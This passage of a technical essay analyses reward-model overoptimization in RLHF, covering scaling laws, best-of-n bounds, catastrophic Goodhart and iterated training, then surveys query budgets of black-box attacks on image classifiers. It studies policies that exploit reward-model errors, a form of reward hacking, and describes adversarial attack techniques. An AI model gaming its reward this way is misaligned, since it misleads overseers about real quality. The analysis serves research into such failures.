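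Their formula also gives a first estimate of how much fresh comparisons between rounds of optimization help, which a count of scored outputs per round can't provide. Suppose a developer retrains the reward model k times, the distances covered in each round add up, and α and β stay the same. The final gold reward then rises by β·d·ln k. For the invented pipeline, d is √10, or about 3.2, and ln 5 is about 1.6, so five rounds instead of one would add about 5β. However, each round would cover only 0.4 nats, and the formula probably fails at such short distances. The team had not tested the prediction with repeated rounds.

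Part of the loss from an imperfect reward model is unavoidable and fairly harmless. Suppose its score equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, 80% of any rise in the score is real improvement. More optimization then always helps, though by less than the score rises. Such noise can't explain why the gold reward fell in the experiments. Gao and colleagues think the policy had moved to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

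The results may not fully apply to human raters, because reward models tend to resemble one another and a small one may copy a large one better than it copies people.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO can test whether removing the reward model removes the problem. Gleave had suspected that the exploitation would remain in an implicit form, and results from Rafailov and colleagues support him. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which fit the same comparisons with different loss functions. For each, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that ties the policy to the reference policy. GPT-4 then judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

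With all three methods, loosening the constraint at first raised the win rate, and loosening it further lowered it. IPO was the least affected, and its largest model showed little or no decline. With a loose constraint, the policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse over the rest while the divergence kept growing.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the hump and the use of d, but they can't show which of the two formulas is right. The judge was GPT-4, so the decline is in a language model's opinion of the summaries, not in human raters' opinion.

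The usual checks during training would not have revealed the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implicit reward predicted the raters' choices was almost unrelated to summary quality. The divergence was clearly related to summary quality, so it is more useful to monitor in a run with no scored outputs.

### How error in the reward model limits best-of-n

Two theoretical papers from 2025 examine best-of-n with a flawed reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the selected output can fall short of what a good comparison policy would give. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their bound is roughly

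shortfall ≲ C/n + ε·√n

leaving out constants and a logarithm. C measures how rare the good outputs are under the reference policy, and ε is the typical error of the reward model on the reference policy's outputs (the square root of its mean squared error). The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output.

The second term grows because selection favors errors. An error of size E on a share p of the outputs adds p·E² to the mean squared error, so it can be as large as ε/√p while the root-mean-square error stays at ε. Best-of-n is likely to sample from a group that makes up 1/n of the outputs, where the error can be as large as ε·√n. A test on ordinary outputs would barely detect it.

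With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms balance at n = 100, or 3.6 nats, where each is 0.1. At n = 60,000, or 10 nats, the second term is 2.4, which is more than the whole range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing. These numbers only illustrate the bound's shape, since the constants are missing. The bound also describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the shortfall does grow as ε·√n, but a reward model with milder mistakes could do much better. On grade-school mathematics problems, they found that accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, as expected.

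Their remedy replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which depends on the average squared ratio between new and old probabilities. For best-of-n without repeats, that average is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. It rises from 32 at n = 64 to 30,000 at n = 60,000, while the KL divergence rises from 3.17 to 10. The χ² divergence limits the damage from any scoring error whose mean square on ordinary outputs is known. Their algorithm draws n outputs, ignores those that score below a threshold, and chooses among the rest with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds it. Drawing more samples then improves the approximation without increasing the optimization pressure. In their experiments, accuracy stayed about level or improved as n grew.

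In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a gentler fix called soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(s × score). When s is zero, every output is equally likely to be picked, so the policy doesn't change. As s grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With two candidates scoring 1 and 0 and s = 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time. In a small experiment with a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

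Aminian and colleagues also bound the gain in true reward that selection can produce. If selection uses the true reward, which can't exceed R, the gain is at most

R · √(KL/2)

and a flawed reward model adds a second term for its errors. The square root matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where reward rises in proportion to d. As a limit, though, it is useful only for small divergences. At 2 nats, or an n of about 19, it allows a gain of R, which is already the largest gain possible. At 10 nats it says nothing. For small divergences the bound is reassuring, since a policy that has hardly moved can't have gained or lost much. That reassurance depends on rewards having a maximum.

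### Large rewards at almost no cost in nats

Standard reward models have no built-in maximum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that without one, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero. The result holds if the rewards of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of exceeding a high value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

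The construction is simple. Take all outputs that score above t, and raise their total probability from p(t) to c/t, keeping their relative proportions. Since a share c/t of outputs now scores above t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The cost is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / p(t) )

The first factor shrinks as t grows, because the policy needs to produce the extreme outputs less often. The logarithm grows, because those outputs were rarer to begin with. Under a heavy tail, the first factor shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so their product falls. The table shows how many nats it takes to add at least 10 to the average reward when p(t) falls as 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and as e^(−t) (not heavy-tailed).

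| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t afterwards | Nats if p(t) = 1/t³ | Nats if p(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy in the last row differs from the reference policy in one output out of 100,000, so almost any sample would look normal and the KL divergence is small. If the extreme scores are errors and the true quality of the outputs has a light tail, the policy is no better than the reference policy, although its average score is much higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

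This is the strongest objection to the nat as a unit of optimization, because it removes the assumption that a small divergence means a small effect. How much it matters in practice depends on whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, and the evidence so far suggests they aren't. Kwa and colleagues tested two, one based on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the other with 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 outputs from a chat model, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would need 13 nats of divergence to raise its average score by 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger search might find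 a worse case.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and ordinary training may never find them. A training algorithm learns from outputs that the policy actually produces, so the policy would first have to produce the extreme ones by chance. Their scores would stand out, and a developer who read the highest-scoring outputs of each batch would have a good chance of noticing. Capping the reward prevents the problem, but it also hides extreme rewards that are genuine. An agent that trades shares, for example, should care about rare, huge losses, which a cap would hide. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to become more likely as developers train systems on real-world outcomes of this kind.

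Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. If a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers, and enough optimization will bring quality back to average. KL divergence can't be used to detect this problem, because it doesn't measure which outputs the reward model gets wrong.

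### What a figure in nats supports

The divergence is an average over responses, so very different policies can have the same divergence. One policy at about 10 nats may draw every response from the top one in 22,000 of the reference policy's outputs. Another may match the reference policy nine times out of ten and draw the tenth response from a set that has probability e^(−100) under the reference policy, which no feasible best-of-n selection would have found. A developer who has measured the divergence already has the log ratio of every sampled response and could publish the highest values along with the mean. A sample of a few thousand responses would still miss outputs as rare as those in the last row of the table.

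An equivalent n is exact only for best-of-n without ties or repeats. For policies trained in other ways, it works better as a ceiling on how much training has raised the reward model's score. The policy with the highest average score at a given divergence multiplies each output's old probability by an exponential function of its score, and best-of-n comes close to that policy, according to results cited by Beirami and colleagues. An ordinary reinforcement learning run at 10 nats has therefore probably raised the score no more than best-of-60,000 would, and the experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest that it has raised it much less. The ceiling does not hold for heavy-tailed rewards.

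Divergences can be compared directly when they come from the same training method, the same prompts and responses of similar length. Comparing different methods also requires the rise in the reward model's score. The invented pipeline's policy has moved as far as best-of-60,000 selection would move it. If the reward model has light tails, the policy's score has probably risen less than it would have under that selection. How much of the rise reflects the raters' real preferences depends on the 50,000 comparisons behind the reward model.

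## Estimating how many nats a set of comparisons supports

The hypothetical pipeline collected 50,000 comparisons and moved its policy 10 nats. To judge whether that is too far, a developer needs a rule for how many nats a given number of comparisons supports. Researchers have looked for one by varying the number of comparisons and measuring how much optimization the resulting reward model can withstand.

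### What more comparisons bought in synthetic experiments

Gao and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on different numbers of synthetic comparisons and measured their loss on held-out comparisons. A model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.693 (ln 2). With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than that. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Above about 2,000 comparisons, every model improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. More data also reduced overoptimization.

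A small dataset also means few training steps, so the threshold might have reflected too little training rather than too little information. To check this, the team trained for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. This gave a loss of 0.684 and no change in gold reward, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons did much better.

Gao and colleagues warn that the figure of 2,000 may be an artifact of their setup, because larger reward models did not get past the threshold much earlier than small ones, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or a larger dataset.

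"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" does not find a formula for how the amount of data affects overoptimization. The coefficients α and β of its curves changed smoothly with reward model size, but much less cleanly with the number of comparisons.

### A law for comparisons and nats together

Aouad and colleagues proposed such a formula in September 2026. They assume a simplified setting with many possible responses, each with its own gold reward. The rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so knowing one response's reward doesn't help predict another's.

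Each response is an eligible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The model uses the same p for every response, although "Yes, that's right" would suit many prompts and a recipe for onion soup only a few. When p is higher, the eligible answers to different prompts overlap more, so comparisons made on one prompt help more with the next.

Raters compare M pairs, and nobody knows the rewards or the coming prompts when choosing the pairs. The reference policy picks eligible responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is the average of the bell curve. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, provided that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gold reward can then exceed the reference policy's by at most

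gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of the two budgets, K and ln(1 + 2pM), sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If ln(1 + 2pM) is smaller, the comparisons are the constraint, and more nats don't raise the limit. The limit holds for every way of turning comparisons into a policy, so a better reward model can't raise it either. It also holds whether or not the labels are noisy.

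### Where the two limits come from

The limit set by the nats follows from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference policy, plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. The average of e^f is large only if the reference policy sometimes produces outputs with a very high f. A policy therefore can't make rare outputs common without increasing its KL divergence from the reference policy.

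Aouad and colleagues apply it to t times the reward, measured from the average, where t is any positive number. For a bell curve the average of the exponential is known exactly, and the result is

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The limit is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the two terms equal and gives σ√(2K). At 10 nats this is 4.5σ. If output scores follow a bell curve, a policy that produced only the top one in 22,000 outputs would also use 10 nats and would gain about 4.1σ, so the limit isn't far above what a policy could achieve.

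The comparisons limit how much the policy can gain. Rewards are independent, so the labels give no information about responses that no rater saw, and the expected reward of those responses is the average. Any gain over that average has to come from responses that raters compared and that are eligible for the current prompt. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM are eligible. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of these every time.

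The best of N draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with N. The exponential of the best reward is one of the N exponentials, so it can't exceed their sum. Averaging that sum, taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, where the 1 covers prompts for which no compared response is eligible. This is why a number of comparisons can be converted into nats. With 100,000 responses the limit is 4.8σ, and the expected best of that many draws is about 4.4σ.

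### How much of the limit a developer can reach

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy comes close to the upper limit on nats. With M comparisons, they take a fixed set of √(2M) responses and have raters compare every pair once. For 50,000 comparisons, the set has 316 responses, and 49,770 comparisons cover all the pairs. Without noise, these comparisons rank the whole set. To use K nats, the policy draws about e^K eligible responses from the set at random and returns the highest-ranked one.

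For large budgets this policy gains nearly

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(p√(2M)) ) )

If p stays fixed as M grows, the number of nats in this formula is about half the number in the upper limit, so the two gains differ by a factor of at most about √2.

Noise has little effect in this construction because each of the 316 responses takes part in 315 comparisons. The policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they won, so most mistakes by individual raters cancel out. The proof covers Bradley–Terry labels, with a constant that depends on how noisy the labels are.

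The construction's guarantee holds only when p√(2M) is at least 4, and real pipelines can fall short of that. The construction also lets the designer choose a reference policy that produces only responses from the ranked set whenever one of them is eligible, whereas a language model's reference policy spreads its probability over far more outputs than raters could ever compare. The lower number of nats is therefore what some pipeline could achieve with M well-placed comparisons, and an ordinary pipeline may not reach it.

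### The invented pipeline's 10 nats

In the table, the upper figure is ln(1 + 2pM), the lower figure is ln(p√(2M)), and the last column gives the largest possible gain with unlimited nats.

| Comparisons (M) | Overlap (p) | Upper figure (nats) | Lower figure (nats) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 4.1σ |
| 50,000 | 1 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 4.8σ |
| 1,400,000 | 1 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 5.4σ |
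| 50,000 | 0.01 | 6.9 | none | 3.7σ |
| 1,400,000 | 0.01 | 10.2 | 2.8 | 4.5σ |
| 50,000 | 1/25,000 | 1.6 | none | 1.8σ |

With full overlap, the hypothetical pipeline's 50,000 comparisons support between 5.8 and 11.5 nats. Its 10 nats fall inside that range, so the law doesn't determine whether the run used too many. In the best case, the first 5.8 nats could have been useful, while the remaining 4.2 may or may not have been.

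Buying more comparisons changes little. A developer with 1.4 million comparisons, 28 times as many, raises the upper figure from 11.5 to 14.8 nats and the largest gain by about 14%, and only if the policy moves further. At 10 nats, the limit on the gain is 4.5σ with either dataset, because 10 nats is below both upper figures. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds 2.3 nats to the upper figure and half as much to the lower one.

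Overlap matters much more. With p = 0.01, the upper figure for 50,000 comparisons falls to 6.9 nats, and the invented policy has gone at least 3 nats further than its comparisons can support. The guarantee behind the lower figure no longer applies, since p√(2M) is only 3.2. In the last row, an extreme case, each compared response is eligible for one prompt in 25,000, so a prompt has about four compared answers on average, and no policy can use more than 1.6 nats.

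Nobody has measured p for a real system. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure and say that their analysis doesn't depend much on it. They are right about the shape of the law, since p only shifts the logarithm. But estimating an actual number of nats requires guessing p, and a guess that is off by a factor of 100 moves the upper figure by 4.6 nats.

### How well the square root of the logarithm fits

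If a policy uses as many nats as its comparisons support, the law predicts that its gain grows with √(ln M). Aouad and colleagues tested this with their 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter chat model. They paired the responses to each prompt, using each response once, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. They then trained reward models of three sizes on subsets of at least 600 comparisons.

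They then ran best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of n they tried, then fitted a straight line to those peaks against each of several functions of M. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that the line explains.

| Reward model and labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
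| 0.6 billion, noise-free, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noise-free, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Tilting reweights the 8,192 responses in proportion to an exponential function of their scores, which approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For the noisy rows, the team drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noise-free labels, about twice the rate at which the invented pipeline's labels differ from the majority answer.

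The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly separate √(ln M) from ln M, because the two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On the smallest reward model a statistical test found no difference between them, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. With noise-free labels √(ln M) fitted better on the two larger reward models. If both curves pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the total improvement since 600 is 21% larger at 1.4 million than at 300,000 under √(ln M), and 25% larger under ln M. That difference is negligible for a developer deciding how many comparisons to buy.

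The formula fitted even though the gold rewards did not follow a bell curve. On the four prompts that the team examined, the distributions leaned towards low scores, so the best responses stood out less than a bell curve would predict.

The fits are for the height of the peak, not the number of nats at which it occurs. Best-of-8,192 reaches 8.0 nats and tilting a pool of 8,192 responses can't exceed 9.0, so neither method reached the invented pipeline's 10 nats or the upper figure of 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons. The team also increased M by adding prompts, from two at the smallest M to 1,000 at the largest, so part of the growth may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of answers. The invented pipeline collected two comparisons on each of 25,000 prompts instead of 300 on each of a few, and the experiments don't show whether that is better or worse.

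The smallest dataset is also hard to reconcile with the threshold that Gao and colleagues found. The ten reward models behind each fit were evenly spaced in √(ln M), which puts about three of them at 2,000 comparisons or fewer. The fits would not have been so close if the curves had been flat in that range. The newer reward models started from stronger pretrained models, which may be why they learned something from a few hundred comparisons.

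### Why the fit doesn't confirm the theory behind it

In the simplified world, the pairs from these experiments would be almost useless. If every response appears in only one pair, a label shows only that a response beat its partner. The winner of a random pair is on average 0.56σ above the mean, and that is the largest possible gain whether raters judge 600 pairs or 300,000. The test prompts were also new, so no rater had compared responses to them, and with independent rewards a policy would have gained nothing on them.

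The gold reward still grew, because the reward models learned features that responses share, such as whether the code runs or the answer addresses the question. The assumption of independent rewards rules out such shared features. The experiments therefore support √(ln M) as a description of how gold reward grows, but they don't test the argument Aouad and colleagues used to derive it.

Shared features can also push the number of nats above the upper limit. In the example of raters who prefer French answers, a dozen comparisons were enough to justify a move of 6.9 nats. The law gives at most 3.2 nats for 12 comparisons, because it treats each French answer as unrelated to the others. But the table gives up to 8.3 nats for 2,000 comparisons, and the reward models of Gao and colleagues learned almost nothing from that many. For small datasets the law can give too high or too low a figure, depending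 on how easily the reward model learns what raters like.

The limits apply to the gold reward. In a real pipeline, that reward is the raters' approval, including any approval the policy gets by exploiting their mistakes.

### Choosing which outputs raters compare

Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs are chosen before any labels are seen, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. In their simplified setting with p = 1, an adaptive knockout tournament eliminates one response per comparison, so 50,000 comparisons can find the best of 50,001 responses instead of ranking 316. That would raise the lower figure from 5.8 to 10.8 nats, just under the upper one.

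But the tournament depends on accurate labels. The best response has to win about 16 matches in a row, and if every rater were right 84% of the time, it would win all of them about 6% of the time. When p is below 1, the champion is also often ineligible for the next prompt, so the policy needs a ranking of many good responses, not just a single winner.

If raters compare N outputs per query instead of two, the same proof gives an upper figure of ln(1 + NpM). For 50,000 choices among eight outputs with full overlap, that is 12.9 nats, compared with 11.5 for two outputs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) tested pairs made of the best of N responses and either a random one or the worst one, using prompts from a public dataset and preferences from another reward model. With few pairs, a larger N gave more accurate reward models, and best–worst pairs worked better than best–random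 ones. With many pairs, both differences largely disappeared, so a developer could put the effort into collecting more pairs instead.

Choosing informative pairs as training goes on can help too. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on pairs selected by its method, used each model for best-of-8 selection on 1,000 held-out prompts, and had two larger or comparable reward models judge the winners. The winners improved on a randomly chosen response by more than they did with rival ways of selecting pairs. Best-of-8 is only 1.2 nats of optimization, so this doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain at 10 nats.

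### When the reward contains too few bits

Aouad and colleagues assume that responses nobody compared are average, so a policy that optimizes too hard wastes nats but does no harm. Their law can't predict how far quality will fall beyond the peak. Marklund and colleagues study a similar selection problem where quality can fall a long way, because the alternative to a good outcome is worse than average.

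They compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy that knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. A highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, and almost no such arrangement is one that people would want. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between these two cases. They then ask how many bits about people's wishes a reward function needs if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. The answer is at least

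D / a

where a is the largest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold value, and the other with a probability equal to roughly what an agent achieves by maximizing an uninformed reward.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an uninformed reward achieves 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable more than one time in a million, the reward function needs at least 2.3 million bits. The invented pipeline's comparisons contain at most about 18,000 bits, which could be enough only if some outcome were attainable at least one time in about 7,700. The bound divides by a because naming one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives, and specifying each one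 takes bits.

This theorem also assumes that outcomes have independent rewards. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups with equal reward, so that one label covers a whole group. They argue that grouping hardly reduces the number of bits needed, because the outcomes in a group would tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their conclusion depends heavily on this correlation. If a group had 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable one time in 1,000, the agent could reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the number of bits needed would fall by a factor of about 600. The answer again depends on how well reward models generalize, which p measures only crudely.

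Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with any number of bits above zero, some reward function optimized at some strength beats the harmless ignorant policy, so the theorem doesn't imply that 18,000 bits are useless. The optimization in that proof has a KL penalty, much as RLHF does. But the proof only shows that a suitable strength exists, whereas Aouad and colleagues estimate how large it is under their own assumptions. Chat answers at 10 nats are also far from an agent that knows its world completely, so the theorem is more a warning about systems that act on their own than a criticism of the invented pipeline.

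### Several rounds of comparisons

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer can ease the problem by continuing to learn people's preferences while the agent acts, instead of fixing the reward function in advance. Their theorem doesn't cover that case, but the formula of Gao and colleagues for retraining the reward model k times does. Each of k equal rounds over a total distance d adds (d/k) · (α − β·ln(d/k)) to the gold reward, and together they give

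R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

Both coefficients still have to stay constant, and distances have to add up. Even then, rounds do not reduce the part of the loss that α represents, such as random noise in the reward model.

If α and β stay constant, the formula implies that after k rounds the gold reward peaks at k times the single-round distance, or k² times the divergence, and that the peak is k times as high. Five rounds would move a peak from 10 nats to 250. But α and β can stay constant only if each new reward model scores the current policy's outputs as accurately as the original one scored the reference policy's. A developer who splits 50,000 comparisons into five batches of 10,000, and trains each reward model on its own batch, is unlikely to get that accuracy.

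Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the raters, and each round collected one comparison of the newest policy's outputs on each of 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and the trained reward model's score moved closer to the gold reward. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. That slowdown is compatible with the formula, since ln k rises by 0.69 at the second round but only 0.29 at the fourth.

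Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But more data does not explain all of the benefit of rounds. When each round's reward model learned from only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the results were still much better than after one round, even though the number of comparisons was the same and only the outputs they covered had changed.

The assumption that distances add up across rounds requires starting each round from the policy that the last one produced, which worked badly in the simulation. Those policies had already overoptimized and could not recover, and their average gold reward in the third and fourth rounds did not rise above the starting level. Resetting to the reference policy before every round was the most reliable choice. Resetting only part of the way gave steady improvement but did not catch up with a full reset. Resetting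 limits how far the policy can move, so it also rules out the long distances that make the formula's predictions so large.

The simulation also gives reason to read a figure such as 11.5 nats cautiously. Under the law, 1,000 comparisons support at most 7.6 nats, but Wolf and colleagues saw the gold reward collapse only beyond about 200 nats in the first round. They used PPO, which needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may therefore go well past the upper figure before it reaches the largest gain its comparisons allow. If the invented pipeline used PPO to reach its 10 nats, it probably stopped short of that gain.

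## Comparing the budget with those of black-box attacks

Security researchers have long counted the queries needed to fool an image classifier, and their counts give us something outside RLHF to compare with the invented pipeline's budget of 50,000 comparisons. Those counts have fallen a great deal since 2018, only partly because attacks have improved.

### Query budgets since 2018

An attacker who sees a classifier's confidence scores learns something from almost every query, because each change to the picture slightly shifts the confidence in the right label. But an attacker who sees only the label gets the same answer until the picture has changed enough to get a different one. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues compared the two cases on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The median attack needed about 11,550 queries with scores, and about 2.7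 million with labels alone, to make the classifier give a label the attacker had chosen.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that gets a graded signal from labels. The attack picks a direction in which to change the picture, then finds by repeated halving how far it must go before the label flips. That distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the attack can keep adjusting the direction to shorten the distance. Against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, it used 71,100 queries per image to reach an average distortion of 6.98, and 237,342 to reach 3.11. Distortion is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the picture. An older attack that walks at random along the boundary between labels needed 123,407 queries for a distortion of 5.98.

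Later papers capped the number of queries and reported how often the attack succeeded. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack that fooled ResNet-50 on 67% of images within 1,000 queries. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) reports one that used a surrogate and fooled VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, on 65.5% of images within 100 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that did about as well on ResNet-50 without a surrogate.

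| Attack | Year | Response | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, chosen label | 2018 | scores | 11,550 (median) | 99% success |
| Ilyas and colleagues, chosen label | 2018 | label only | 2.7 million (median) | 90% success |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2018 | label only | 71,100 | distortion 6.98 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2018 | label only | 237,342 | distortion 3.11 |
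| Shukla and colleagues | 2021 | label only | at most 1,000 | 67% success |
| Park and colleagues, with surrogate | 2024 | label only | at most 100 | 65.5% success |
| Park and colleagues, with surrogate | 2024 | label only | at most 250 | 69.2% success |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | label only | at most 100 | 66% success |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | label only | at most 500 | 92% success |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | label only | at most 3,000 | 100% success |
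| *GuidedRay*, any wrong label | 2026 | label only | at most 5,000 | 94% success |
| *GuidedRay*, chosen label | 2026 | label only | at most 5,000 | 40% success |

Two label-only attacks from 2025 refine the search over directions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add momentum, so that each step is based on where the search is heading, and report beating 13 earlier methods in query efficiency. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use surrogate models to guide the search and report beating 11.

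*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives a figure of a few dozen queries for attacks that see scores and thousands for attacks that see only labels. The figure for label-only attacks looks out of date. When Liu and colleagues capped their attack at 100 queries, the median successful attack took 20. Recent attacks that use scores can also need more than a few dozen queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses 360 or 720 per image for attacks that work through an image generator.

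Many papers average query counts only over the images on which the attack succeeded. Shukla and colleagues report an average of about 46 queries, but their attack failed on a third of the images after 1,000 queries. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries raises the average to about 356. Liu and colleagues succeeded on every image within their cap of 3,000 queries, so their average of 180 needs no such correction.

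### What made the attacks cheaper

Much of the reduction in queries comes from allowing a larger change to the picture. Shukla and colleagues and Liu and colleagues let every value in the picture shift by up to 5% of its range. A ResNet-50 input has 150,528 values, so if all of them shift by the full 5%, the L2 distortion is 19.4 with values scaled from 0 to 1. If Cheng and colleagues used the same scale, that is nearly three times the 6.98 they reached with 71,100 queries.

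Shukla and colleagues also ran the 2018 attack with their cap of 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 7.6% of images with a distortion limit of 5 and on 32.5% with a limit of 20. Their own attack succeeded on 20% and 67% at the same limits, so it still failed on most images at the lower one. The 2018 attack did better at the higher limit than its reputation suggests.

Attackers also save queries by searching a smaller space. Liu and colleagues derive how many random directions are enough to give an even chance that one points even slightly towards the most damaging direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.1. Under a favourable assumption about a constant, small pictures with 3,072 values require about 15 trillion directions. This count grows exponentially with the number of values, and the same formula gives only about 11,500 directions for 972 values. Shukla and colleagues searched a space with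 about that many values, using coarse patterns enlarged to cover the whole picture. The choice of space also matters. Attacks using smooth wave patterns succeeded on 67% of images, compared with 33% for a similar set of random patterns.

A surrogate model supplies search directions without querying the target. Park and colleagues used off-the-shelf classifiers as surrogates, with architectures different from the target's. Their attack checked each direction against the target's labels and switched to ordinary search when the surrogate's directions stopped helping. At 100 queries it reached 65.5%, while the best competing attack reached 11.4%. One competitor that also used a surrogate reached only 6.3%, so the result depends heavily on how an attack uses its surrogate.

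A surrogate is less useful when it resembles the target less closely. Park and colleagues' attack did about half as well against a different ImageNet classifier, at 34%. On small images, adversarial training of the target cut the attack's success at 1,000 queries from 79% to 22.5%. In a toy test from *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, an attack that relied entirely on a surrogate fooled the target in only 29% of runs, because it often crossed the surrogate's decision boundary without crossing the target's.

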